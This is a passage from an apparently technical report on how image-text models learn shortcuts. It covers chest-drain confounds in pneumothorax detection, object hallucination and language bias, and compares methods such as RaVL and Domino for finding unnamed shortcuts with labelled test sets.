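Others have since added more labels. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students searched CheXpert, another public set of chest X-rays, until they had found 300 images with both a pneumothorax and a drain. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two co-authors without medical training studied guidelines and labelled drains in 3,709 pneumothorax images from NIH-CXR14. Both were certain about 3,543 of them. A detector trained on these labels reached an AUC of about 0.9, including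 on images that a radiologist had labelled, so recognizing a drain doesn't seem to require a radiologist.

These labels covered only images with a pneumothorax. Sourget and colleagues trained a similar detector to label the rest, and Pedersen and colleagues reused the results. The detector's labels are a weak point in both studies. Pedersen and colleagues report that three of the five images they inspected contained a drain despite being labeled "no drain". They present these images as standout examples, so the figure is not an estimate of the error rate.

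The detector may also have reported many drains that were not there. By the counts in Pedersen and colleagues' paper, it found drains in 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax. In the hand-labelled CheXpert images that Olesen and colleagues used, the share was 15% for women and 23% for men. Differences between the hospitals could explain some of this gap, but the detector was trained only on patients with a pneumothorax and may have mistaken other tubes for drains.

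Such errors could affect the results considerably. If many of the comparison images labelled "drain" have no drain, a drain again helps the model pick out the real pneumothoraces in that group. The errors would widen the gap for a model that relies on drains. With correct labels, a matched comparison might not reveal the shortcut at all.

Olesen and colleagues give a reason for caution even about the hand labels. They found drains in 43% of women and 50% of men with a pneumothorax in their subset of NIH-CXR14, compared with 80% in the radiologist's test set.

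### Do reports mention drains?

Reports mention drains, often in detail. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) includes instructions for a language model that extracts mentions of drains from reports, with names such as "pleural drain", "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube". The categories in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) include the tube's side, the position of its tip, and whether it is new, moved, removed or unchanged.

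The reports therefore mentioned the drains, but nobody had turned those mentions into a label. An auditor could have searched the reports for all these names and found the correlation between drains and pneumothorax without looking at an image.

The search would be less reliable for finding untreated patients, because a report may not mention a drain that is present. Suppose that 80 of 100 pneumothorax images show a drain and that reports mention three-quarters of them. The search would find 60 drains, but 20 of the remaining 40 images would also show one. Half of the supposedly untreated group would then be treated patients, which could hide much of a model's weakness on untreated patients.

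It is uncertain how often reports mention the tubes in an image. Cheplygina and colleagues compared their own labels with labels derived from reports in PadChest, a Spanish collection. For chest drains, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. However, they chose the 1,011 images because the existing labels listed at least one of four kinds of tube, so we can't use the sample to estimate how often a report leaves out every tube in the image.

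Mentioning drains in the text may not prevent the shortcut either. Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *RadPRISM*, used a language model to divide the reports of 203,602 examinations into 19 topics, including chest drains. They then trained a model to match images and text separately for each topic. The model detected drains with an AUC of 0.955 and, on X-rays from another hospital, pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.973.

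But Drexel and colleagues found that the point in the image the model weighted most heavily for pneumothorax lay inside the area outlined by radiologists only 10% of the time, compared with 98% for enlarged hearts. The low figure would be expected if the model relied on drains, but a coarse map of the model's attention can also miss a very thin pneumothorax. The 10% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 30%.

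### Can a gap prove a shortcut?

Patients with drains differ from those without in ways that affect how hard the diagnosis is. Doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is easier to see. Once the drain works, the lung expands again and the remaining air becomes harder to see. A pneumothorax could therefore be easier or harder to detect in patients with drains, and a model with no shortcut could still do better on one group.

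*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that an apparent gap between patient groups can reflect their mix of conditions instead of the model's behaviour. It also mentions that some NIH-CXR14 images labelled positive for pneumothorax (air outside the lung) were taken after treatment. If the air is no longer visible, a model may have to rely on the chest drain to match the label.

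A performance gap between two groups can also come from a third feature. Classifiers for pneumothorax often perform differently for men and women, which earlier researchers suspected was due to anatomy. Olesen and colleagues found that the gap was statistically significant in an ordinary CheXpert test set, but not after they made images with drains equally common for men and women. They conclude that the drain shortcut caused much of the gap, because drains are more common in men without a pneumothorax than in women without one.

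It is also unclear how much the MedCLIP results reveal about training on image-text pairs, because MedCLIP's training doesn't require each image to have its own report. It extracts medical concepts from the data and trains the model to match images and texts that share them, even if the image and text come from different patients. This is closer to using class labels than CLIP's loss is.

Pedersen and colleagues also trained their probes on 69,625 images with pneumothorax labels. The encoder may only have made drains detectable, and the probes may have learned from the labels to use them to predict pneumothorax. Sourget and colleagues' zero-shot tests avoid this problem because they involve no further training.

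### Metal clips and enlarged hearts

PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions from medical papers, is closer to the models this report covers. Varma and colleagues tested one version of it with a method that groups similar parts of images and compares accuracy with and without them. They found that metal clips in patients' clothing affected how well the model recognized an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). Its accuracy on images with the condition was 15.3 percentage points higher when clips were visible.

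Doctors don't put clips on patients because of an enlarged heart, so the cause is less obvious than with drains. Clips might be more common in patients of a certain age or sex, or in a certain kind of examination, and the model might be responding to that difference.

The evidence is also thin. Varma and colleagues had no enlarged-heart labels for their 489 test images, so they used another model's predictions as the labels. PubMedCLIP recognized only 14.0% of the images with an enlarged heart. Given this and its accuracy on the other images (91.9%) and overall (74.2%), about 111 images had an enlarged heart, and the model recognized about 16 of them. The 15.3-point difference depends on how those few correct answers were split between images with and without clips. The difference is a good reason to test whether the model relies on clips, but it doesn't establish that the clips caused it.

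### Changing the image

Editing an image gives stronger evidence because it can change one feature while leaving the patient the same. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to remove the pneumothorax from X-rays but keep the drain. A classifier still predicted pneumothorax, which they attribute to the drain.

The edit was difficult because the image generator had learned the same correlation. Such generators sometimes removed the equipment too when researchers prompted them to remove a disease. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore marked one area of the image to change and another to keep, and restored the second area to its original state at every editing step.

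*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that after an image is edited, the shape or texture of the filled-in patch can reveal what used to be there. A convincing test therefore needs control edits, which alter an irrelevant part of the image in the same way. Neither Sourget and colleagues nor Pedersen and colleagues edited any images, so their evidence on drains in CLIP-type models is weaker than the evidence from *RadEdit*, which concerns a different classifier.

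For skin cancer, the best-known incidental feature is the ink that doctors use to mark a suspicious spot before removing tissue for testing. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested for it in OpenFlamingo, a family of general-purpose models that generate text. They didn't start with ink. They used a CLIP-type model to score how well each of about 20,000 words fitted each skin image, then looked for a direction $v_k$ in OpenFlamingo's internal activations that predicted the score for word $k$. The importance of the word was

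$$\psi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, $N$ is the number of images, and $S$ is the log-probability of the answer "malignant". A positive value means that a small step in the direction of the word makes "malignant" more likely.

"Tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) were among the words that most raised the predicted probability of cancer. The images that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink. Janizek and colleagues then drew dots of that colour on artificial pictures of skin, and the predicted probability rose. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the ink raised the probability only on dark skin. A shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on training.

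Janizek and colleagues confirmed by experiment that a second OpenFlamingo model was less likely to answer "malignant" for pictures of a face, neck or scalp than for plain skin. On chest X-rays, their method also picked out "wiring", which matched images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. They consider this an obvious shortcut for telling normal from abnormal X-rays, but they didn't test it by adding or removing wires.

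Models can also use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one of six conditions to normal chest X-rays, then checked whether the predictions for the other five changed. They tested two classifiers trained on class labels and two larger general models for chest X-rays, ELIXR-B and Ark+. Adding one condition changed the predictions for the others in all four models. For example, adding a lung mass raised Ark+'s predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points.

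Two radiologists reviewed 800 of the edited images. They judged 93% to be realistic and found the intended condition in 89% to 99%, depending on which of the six conditions it was. But the edits often added conditions that Cooke and colleagues had not asked for. For most of the other conditions, 35% to 50% of the images also showed an enlarged heart, and for fluid in the lungs, 92% did. A model that reported an enlarged heart in these images may have been right. The evidence of shortcuts is stronger for pairs of conditions that rarely appeared together in the edited images, such as a lung mass and a hernia.

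## Do models that generate text learn shortcuts the same way?

Models that generate text can learn some of the same shortcuts as scoring models, such as linking a background with a word. They can also learn to answer from the wording of the question without using the image, which contrastive training does not reward.

Developers usually fine-tune these models on instruction data, where each example has an image, an instruction or question, and a free-text answer. Each example is still an image-text pair, but the model learns to produce only the answer part of the text. For a photograph of a kitchen, the question might be "What appliances can you see?" and the answer "A stove and a refrigerator." The example has no class label and no record that the room is a kitchen.

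As with LLaVA, training raises the probability of the answer, one token at a time. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it falls whenever the next token becomes easier to predict, whether the model uses the image, the question or the answer so far.

CLIP's loss could not fall below the value for random guessing if its image encoder gave every picture the same vector. A text-generating model, however, could ignore its images and still lower its loss considerably by learning which answers usually follow which questions.

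### Two routes to a refrigerator

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 1,000 photographs of rooms, each with the question "Is there a refrigerator?" Half of the rooms are kitchens. Refrigerators appear in 90% of the kitchens and 10% of the other rooms. The average loss depends on what the model uses:

| Information used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None ("yes" always has a probability of 50%) | 0.69 |
| Whether the room is a kitchen | 0.33 |
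| Whether there is a refrigerator | 0 |

A model that always recognizes refrigerators gains nothing from recognizing kitchens. But some refrigerators are partly hidden or look like cupboards. Suppose that the visible details in one kitchen are four times as likely without a refrigerator as with one. The kitchen alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour, so the combined odds are

$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{9}{4}$$

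or a probability of 69%. The model answers "yes" although the details point the other way. This is the best guess for photographs like those in training. In a collection where only half of the kitchens have refrigerators, the same details would make the probability 20%.

The other kind of shortcut relies on text instead of the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?" in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. A model can answer this question from memorized appliance sizes. Words already in the answer can have a similar effect. For example, after "a stove, a sink and a", the word "refrigerator" is likely whatever the picture shows.

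A single dataset can contain shortcuts in both its text and its images. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) examined an image-text dataset for detecting sarcasm. The word "weather" in the text and a ceramic mug in the image each tended to occur with the label "sarcastic". An auditor who checked only the images would miss the shortcut in the text.

### Learning answers without the images

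Brown and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from the text of its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions and answers about indoor scenes. The questions used the same templates as VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, but came from different scenes. These are the VSI-Bench scores with and without the video:

| | With video | Without video |
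|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 |

After fine-tuning, the model scored higher without the video than the original model had with it. One reason is that the answers are predictable. For example, the answer to over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2". A team that tested only with the video would see a gain of 20.4 points and might attribute it all to better spatial understanding.

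Shortcuts are unusually easy to learn from template questions. Brown and colleagues also trained a text-only language model on part of each of several test sets and scored it on the rest. This training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench but lowered it by 0.7 on MMMU, whose knowledge questions don't follow templates. Instruction data that people write freely may therefore contain fewer patterns that a model can use as shortcuts.

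*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes a method that first trains a model on the instructions and answers without the images, then adds the images. This improved benchmark performance, which the paper attributes more to the model using existing knowledge to "shortcut" the problem than to a better starting point for learning to use images.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Text-generating models sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues had five models describe COCO photographs. LLaVA named an absent object in 32.7% of its short captions, compared with 3.7% for InstructBLIP.

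The models often hallucinated objects that commonly appear alongside those in the photograph. For four of the models, 56% to 66% of the objects hallucinated in pictures with a dining table were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in COCO. Developers had built most of these models' instruction data from COCO images, so fine-tuning is a plausible source of this pattern. However, chairs and cups also appear with tables in web captions and ordinary text, which the models had learned from earlier.

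The answers in the data may also contain hallucinations. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's instruction data without access to the images, and Li and colleagues suggest that such text can describe things that are not in the images. Training on such descriptions would reward the model for naming objects that fit the scene, whether or not they are visible.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* tests the effect of context more directly, using images in which an object is absent but its usual surroundings remain. The paper's method, PURGE, obtains them in three ways:

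- **Masking.** The researchers blank out the object and leave the background.
- **Inpainting.** They remove the object and fill the gap with new image content.
- **Selection.** A language model suggests things that often accompany the object. A detector then helps find photographs that contain those things but not the object.

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether the object is in the image has given a false positive. The ranges below cover three versions of the unlearning procedure:

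| Test images | False positives before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 61.2% | 12.3–21.4% |
| Inpainted | 64.8% | 15.8–22.5% |
| Selected | 56.0% | 14.9–19.8% |

Blanking out an object can leave its outline, and inpainting can leave traces, so the selected photographs give the most convincing result. A general tendency to answer "yes" could also cause false positives. As a rough check, the paper's scores on POPE, a yes-no test by Li and colleagues, imply that before unlearning, the three text-generating models wrongly answered "yes" to 19% to 23% of questions about randomly chosen absent objects. The much higher rates in the table suggest that context matters, although the two tests use different images.

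Unlearning here means further training that makes chosen answers less likely. The most successful version in most of the paper's tests minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log P_\theta(y\mid v,q)+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log\left[1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{P_{\theta_0}(y\mid v,q)}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

where $P_\theta(y\mid v,q)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given image $v$ and question $q$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, $\theta_0$ is the model before unlearning and $\theta$ the model during it. The retain set contains answers to preserve, such as "yes" for a refrigerator outside a kitchen. The forget set contains answers to suppress, such as "yes" for a kitchen without a refrigerator. The second term shrinks as the probability of such an answer falls below its original level. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ control how strongly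 and how sharply the loss penalizes those answers.

On 4,000 POPE questions, unlearning corrected 940 of LLaVA-1.6's answers and made 12 right answers wrong, so the models did not simply learn to say "no". But the method requires a list of the objects in each image, which COCO's annotations provide and a collection of images and free text does not.

Unlearning left the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to avoid many of the false positives. The association could still have begun outside the language model, because later layers can learn to correct a problem that started elsewhere. According to the paper, its experiment does not establish a unique causal origin for the associations.

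### When the text outweighs the image

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language bias, where a model follows the wording of a prompt despite what the image shows. One of their pictures shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. Given the prompt "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may fill the blank with "volleyball".

They measured how much of the relevant content the text already covers:

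$$p_{\text{cov}}=\frac{\text{relevant visual details that the text mentions}}{\text{all relevant visual details}}$$

Human annotators decided which details were relevant. If they listed the women, the beach, the ball and the players' feet, the sentence above would cover two of the four, or 0.5. This measure resembles the naming rate, but it applies to a test prompt instead of a training caption.

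Another score measures how strongly the text alone favours a word:

$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\text{text-only answer})}{P(\text{text-only answer})+P(\text{correct answer})}$$

With probabilities of 0.6 for "volleyball" and 0.2 for "soccer", it is 0.75.

The researchers divided the task into four stages. These are stages of answering, not of training, and a model need not work through them internally:

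1. Recognize that the picture shows soccer.
2. Recognize that the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball.
3. Reject the statements that the women are playing volleyball and the men soccer.
4. Fill the blank.

They compared two sets of cases in which the answer from text alone was wrong. In one set, the model gave the same wrong answer with the image, and in the other, the image corrected it. The ranges cover four models:

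| | Same wrong answer with the image | Image corrected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 64–93% right | 78–99% right |
| Stage 2 | 74–89% right | 89–98% right |
| Stage 3 | 16–30% right | 53–61% right |

The models usually recognized the soccer but also agreed that the women were playing volleyball. However, the right answer is "yes" at stages 1 and 2 and "no" at stage 3, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100% at the first two stages and 0% at the third. A tendency to agree may therefore account for part of the drop at stage 3.

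Across 2,839 prompts, greater coverage was associated with more correct completions in four of five models, and a higher $p_{\text{ling}}$ was associated with fewer in all five. The second result follows partly from the definition of $p_{\text{ling}}$, which is exactly 0.5 when the text alone gives the right word and normally higher when it does not. The score therefore also separates easy prompts from hard ones.

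Even when a model answered every question at stages 1 to 3 correctly, its final accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower if $p_{\text{ling}}$ was at least 0.99. The largest drop was from one error in 43 prompts to ten in 99. Fang, Chen and colleagues also found prompts where a small rewording, such as "in front of her" for "up to her", changed the model's answer. They selected these prompts to show that the effect can occur, so the examples don't measure how often it does. They trained no models, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning data caused the bias.

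### SpuriVerse

Many tests for shortcuts cover one or two known features. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* by starting from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from misleading features, and it picked out 1,717. Human reviewers agreed with it on 194. In one, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, which can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy.

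For each candidate, they generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 candidates for which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the feature. With only ten images of each kind, a model with a true accuracy of 70% on both would show such a gap by chance about 11% of the time, and at least one of three such models would about 30% of the time. Since 124 of the 194 candidates passed, chance probably explains only a minority of the 124.

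The benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 1,364 questions, made up of the 124 originals and ten more for each that use generated images with the misleading feature. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models. On the original questions, the best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1% and two open models scored 37.9%, all below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

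Models may score below chance partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models may choose the same wrong answers. The 124 questions are only about 0.2% of the original pool. SpuriVerse shows that many kinds of shortcut exist, but it does not measure how often they cause errors in normal use. The scores are for models available by mid-2025.

Yang, Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the generated images for some of the 124 types and tested it on the others:

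| Fine-tuning data | Original questions, unseen types | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original SpuriVerse questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with misleading features | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

They suggest that the model learned to ignore misleading features in general. But in the generated training examples, the obvious answer is usually wrong, so the model could also have learned to avoid obvious answers. This would explain why it did worse on ordinary questions.

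The order of the answer options may have contributed too. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that option B is correct for more than 60% of the questions in a 1,200-question version of SpuriVerse, and shuffles the options to remove the pattern. If the fine-tuning data had the same imbalance, a model could learn to always choose B and score well above 35.2% without using the image.

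### Results from 2026 models

Newer models are not consistently less prone to shortcuts. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which tests hallucination by changing the context in images, found that Qwen2.5-VL could be much more susceptible than the older LLaVA-NeXT. The PURGE paper (2026) used the same benchmark and reported hallucination rates on the edited images of 12.9% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 7.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.6% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. These are all small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

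The best models now make few errors on simple visual tasks, but they are still not fully reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

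Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed. They did not test for shortcuts, and a model that miscounts mugs may have misread the picture rather than relied on a shortcut.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that need intuitive visual judgement, and attributed 53% of them to errors in visual perception. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Shared shortcuts could produce this pattern, but so could tasks that are hard for every model in the same way.

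### Where does the association come from?

An association between kitchens and refrigerators could come from the language model's earlier training, the image encoder's earlier training or the fine-tuning data.

Some answers clearly come from the language model. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Since their text-only model gained nothing from training on other MMMU questions, most of this success probably comes from knowledge learned before fine-tuning.

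The evidence about the image encoder is weaker. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP encoder pretrained on LAION-400M. On open-ended questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the model was 15 points more accurate when the words in the question and answer often appeared together in LAION captions than when they rarely did. Qu and Xie conclude that LLaVA inherits this pattern from CLIP.

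However, LLaVA showed almost the same pattern with OpenAI's CLIP encoder, which was trained on different data. Qu and Xie suggest that web collections contain similar word combinations. The language model and the instruction data probably share them too, so the result does not show that the encoder causes the pattern.

The before-and-after test on VSI-Bench is good evidence that a model can learn answers from text patterns in fine-tuning data. Evidence that it learns to rely on image context is less direct. *HalluciDoctor* (2023) found that hallucinations in instruction data often involve objects that commonly appear together, such as cars and roads. The researchers added examples with less common combinations of objects and reported fewer hallucinations after training. This supports the idea that the data contributes to hallucinations, though the added examples also changed the dataset's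 size and content.

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) trains a model only on the answer tokens that the image makes easier to predict. For a picture resembling the Mona Lisa, a conventionally trained model described a red hat and blue robe, while the selectively trained model correctly described a black turban and brown robe. The training method can therefore affect how much a model relies on familiar associations.

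A more decisive experiment would fine-tune copies of one model on two sets with the same questions and the same number of images. In the correlated set, refrigerators would appear in 90% of kitchens and 10% of other rooms. In the balanced set, they would appear in half of each. The test would use only rooms without refrigerators and measure

$$\Delta=P(\text{"yes"}\mid\text{kitchen})-P(\text{"yes"}\mid\text{other room})$$

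Suppose $\Delta$ is 10 percentage points before fine-tuning, 8 after training on the balanced set and 35 after training on the correlated set. Then the original model already relied somewhat on kitchens, and the correlation in the fine-tuning data added 27 points compared with balanced data. Repeating the experiment with another image encoder, and then with another language model, would help show where the original 10 points came from. Testing without the images would show how much each copy had learned from the questions alone.

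## How can a labelled test set reveal a shortcut nobody named?

An auditor can leave the training pairs unlabelled and label a much smaller set of test images by class. Class labels for a few hundred photographs of butterflies and beetles are enough to show which ones the model gets wrong. If the mistakes depend on something other than the insect, such as whether the photograph contains flowers, that feature may be a shortcut. The auditor still has to find the feature, because the test images are labelled only by class.

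### Checking a list of objects

Yang and colleagues used an object detector to suggest features. They took object names from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations, and had the detector look for these objects in the images of each class. For each object $s$, they compared the model's accuracy on images with and without it:

$$\delta(s)=\mathrm{acc}(\text{images with }s)-\mathrm{acc}(\text{images without }s)$$

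They ranked the objects by this gap, and a person then judged the ones at the top. This judgment is needed because yellow paint on taxis can produce the same kind of gap as water behind boats.

These are some of the gaps they found for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on ImageNet:

| Class | Object | Class it was confused with | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | Baby | Water bottle | 62.1 points |
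| Can opener | Can | Letter opener | 45.2 points |
| Eraser | Hand | Pencil case | 18.5 points |
| Whistle | Ring | Padlock | 15.2 points |
| Pencil sharpener | Pencil | Pencil case | 8.4 points |

(The paper also gives a figure of 69.1 points for the pacifier.)

ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so Yang and colleagues measured the gaps on its training images. This was reasonable because they had not fine-tuned CLIP on those images. A team that tests a model on the same data used to fine-tune it could miss a shortcut, because the model may have memorized the few images of butterflies without flowers.

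The search can find only objects that are on the list and that the detector recognizes. A list of everyday objects may not include a surgeon's skin markings. Yang and colleagues also removed the names of ImageNet classes from the list, so they could not find cases where the model used one class as a shortcut for another.

A large gap can also come from a core feature. A model may recognize butterflies better when their wings are open, because open wings are easier to see.

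### Finding features without a list

The method that Varma and colleagues developed, RaVL, gets its candidate features from the test images themselves. Its discovery stage has five steps:

1. Classify each test image zero-shot with the fine-tuned model.
2. Cut each image into regions, using either equal quarters or boxes from software that proposes likely objects. Compute a vector for each region with the model's own image encoder, and classify the region as if it were an image.
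3. Group similar region vectors into clusters. One cluster may contain flowers, another wings and another grass.
4. Calculate how often each cluster seems responsible for wrong answers, and discard clusters that score below 0.25.
5. Rank the remaining clusters by how much accuracy changes when they are present.

The clustering method, K-medoids, builds each cluster around its most typical region, called the medoid. Varma and colleagues tried two to five clusters per class in their controlled tests and kept the number that separated the regions most clearly.

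Step 4 uses the influence score. For a cluster $c$ and a class $y$, take the misclassified images of class $y$ that contain a region from the cluster. In each one, find the region that fits the model's wrong answer best. The score is

$$H_c^y=\frac{\text{number of these images whose best-fitting region is in cluster }c}{\text{number of these images}}$$

A class counts only if the model is less accurate on its images with the cluster than on those without it. The cluster's overall score, $H_c$, is its highest score for any class.

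Step 5 uses the performance gap:

$$G_c^y=w_y\,(p_{\text{in}}^y-p_{\text{out}}^y),\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}^y,\,n_{\text{out}}^y)}{n_{\text{in}}^y+n_{\text{out}}^y}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}^y$ is the accuracy on the $n_{\text{in}}^y$ images of class $y$ that contain the cluster, and $p_{\text{out}}^y$ is the accuracy on the $n_{\text{out}}^y$ images that do not. The weight $w_y$ is 1 if the two groups are the same size and close to 0 if one is tiny. The score $G_c$ adds up the gaps for all classes, ignoring their signs.

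Suppose a test set has 200 butterflies and 200 beetles, and one cluster contains flowers:

| | With flowers | Without flowers | Weight | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 100 images, 90% right | 100 images, 40% right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Beetles | 20 images, 30% right | 180 images, 80% right | 0.2 | −0.1 |

For the beetles, the weight is 2 × 20/200 = 0.2, and the weighted gap is 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.1. The cluster's score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

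Only the beetles count towards the influence score, because the model does better on butterflies when there are flowers. The model misclassifies 14 of the 20 beetles with flowers. If a flower is the region that best fits the wrong answer in 11 of those 14, the influence score is 11/14 = 0.79, and the cluster stays in the ranking.

The influence score helps remove core features. Suppose the model recognizes 98 of 100 butterflies with open wings and 32 of 100 with folded wings. An open-wings cluster would have a gap of 0.66 and rank above the flowers. But beetles don't have butterfly wings, so the cluster explains no wrong answers and should drop out at step 4.

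The same step could remove a real shortcut. If none of the beetles in the test set were near flowers, the flower cluster would also have no wrong answers, even though the model misses 60 butterflies without flowers. The method therefore needs enough images of other animals with flowers, and this example has only 20.

RaVL returns a group of image regions, and a person has to look at them and name the feature they share. The affected class is the one where accuracy falls when that feature is absent. Neither score measures whether using the feature is legitimate.

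In ten of the test cases, computing the region vectors took an average of 24.5 seconds on one GPU, and the clustering and scoring took 3.4 seconds. For most teams, labelling the test images would cost much more than running these calculations.

### Methods that look for groups of misclassified images

Three older methods start from the images a model gets wrong. They also use class labels, but they were designed for ordinary image classifiers and work with whole images.

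*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced George, the earliest of the three. George clusters the images of each class by the classifier's internal features. A classifier gives the same answer to images with identical features, so if it is more accurate on butterflies with flowers than on those without, its features must differ between the two groups. In a skin-lesion classifier, benign lesions with and without a brightly coloured patch formed separate clusters, although the labels did not mention patches.

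Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, grouped images that look alike and that the model misclassifies in the same way. Domino chooses the groups to maximize

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is group $j$, $z_i$ is the vector for image $i$ from a separate CLIP-type model, $y_i$ is the true class and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class. A higher $\gamma$ gives more importance to the type of error and less to visual similarity.

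*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) trains a linear classifier for each class to separate the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The classifier can also use CLIP vectors. The images furthest on the wrong side of its boundary are the hardest for the model, and captions whose CLIP vectors point in the same direction suggest what makes them hard.

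This worked well for a planted correlation between age and gender in CelebA. Young men and old women made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. The linear classifiers also separated right from wrong answers more accurately as the planted correlation got stronger, so an auditor can use their accuracy as a rough sign of how systematic the errors are.

Domino identified the known weak group in 36% of 1,235 test cases, which included natural images, medical images and brain recordings. But when the weakness came from a correlation in natural images, a much simpler method, sorting images by their true and predicted classes, did better. The butterfly example suggests why. An auditor can collect all the butterflies the model misses without clustering, and 60 of those 70 (86%) have no flowers.

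It is harder to work out what those 70 photographs have in common, because most of them lack the relevant feature. Varma and colleagues cite a study by Johnson and others in which people often struggled to interpret groups that such methods had found. Automatic descriptions help somewhat. In the correlation cases, Domino ranked the right name for the group first 41% of the time. Descriptions such as "without flowers" may be more difficult, since CLIP-type models learn from captions, which rarely contain negation.

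### How often do these methods find a planted shortcut?

Varma and colleagues compared the methods on their 654 fine-tuned models with known shortcuts. Precision@10 is the percentage of the ten top-ranked regions that contain the planted feature. The columns show the results for all the models and for those with stronger shortcuts, where both of the accuracy gaps used to define a learned shortcut exceed the given number of points:

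| | Over 10 (654 models) | Over 20 (369) | Over 30 (234) | Over 40 (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Method of Yang and colleagues | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| Random order | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| George | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Distilling Failures | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The paper reports that RaVL improved by 191% on its closest competitor, a random order, which scored 21.2. For the strongest shortcuts, the method of Yang and colleagues came second, and RaVL scored about 2.2 times as high.

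RaVL's average of 61.8 corresponds to about six correct regions in the top ten, but results varied widely between models. Of the 363 models fine-tuned on photographs, 192 had at least seven correct regions and 106 had at least nine. An auditor would therefore have had a fairly clear answer for about half of these models and a much less clear one for the rest.

Varma and colleagues also tested how much each part of the scoring contributes, using the 171 CLIP RN50 models fine-tuned on photographs:

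| Clusters ranked by | All 171 models | Gaps over 40 points |
|---|---|---|
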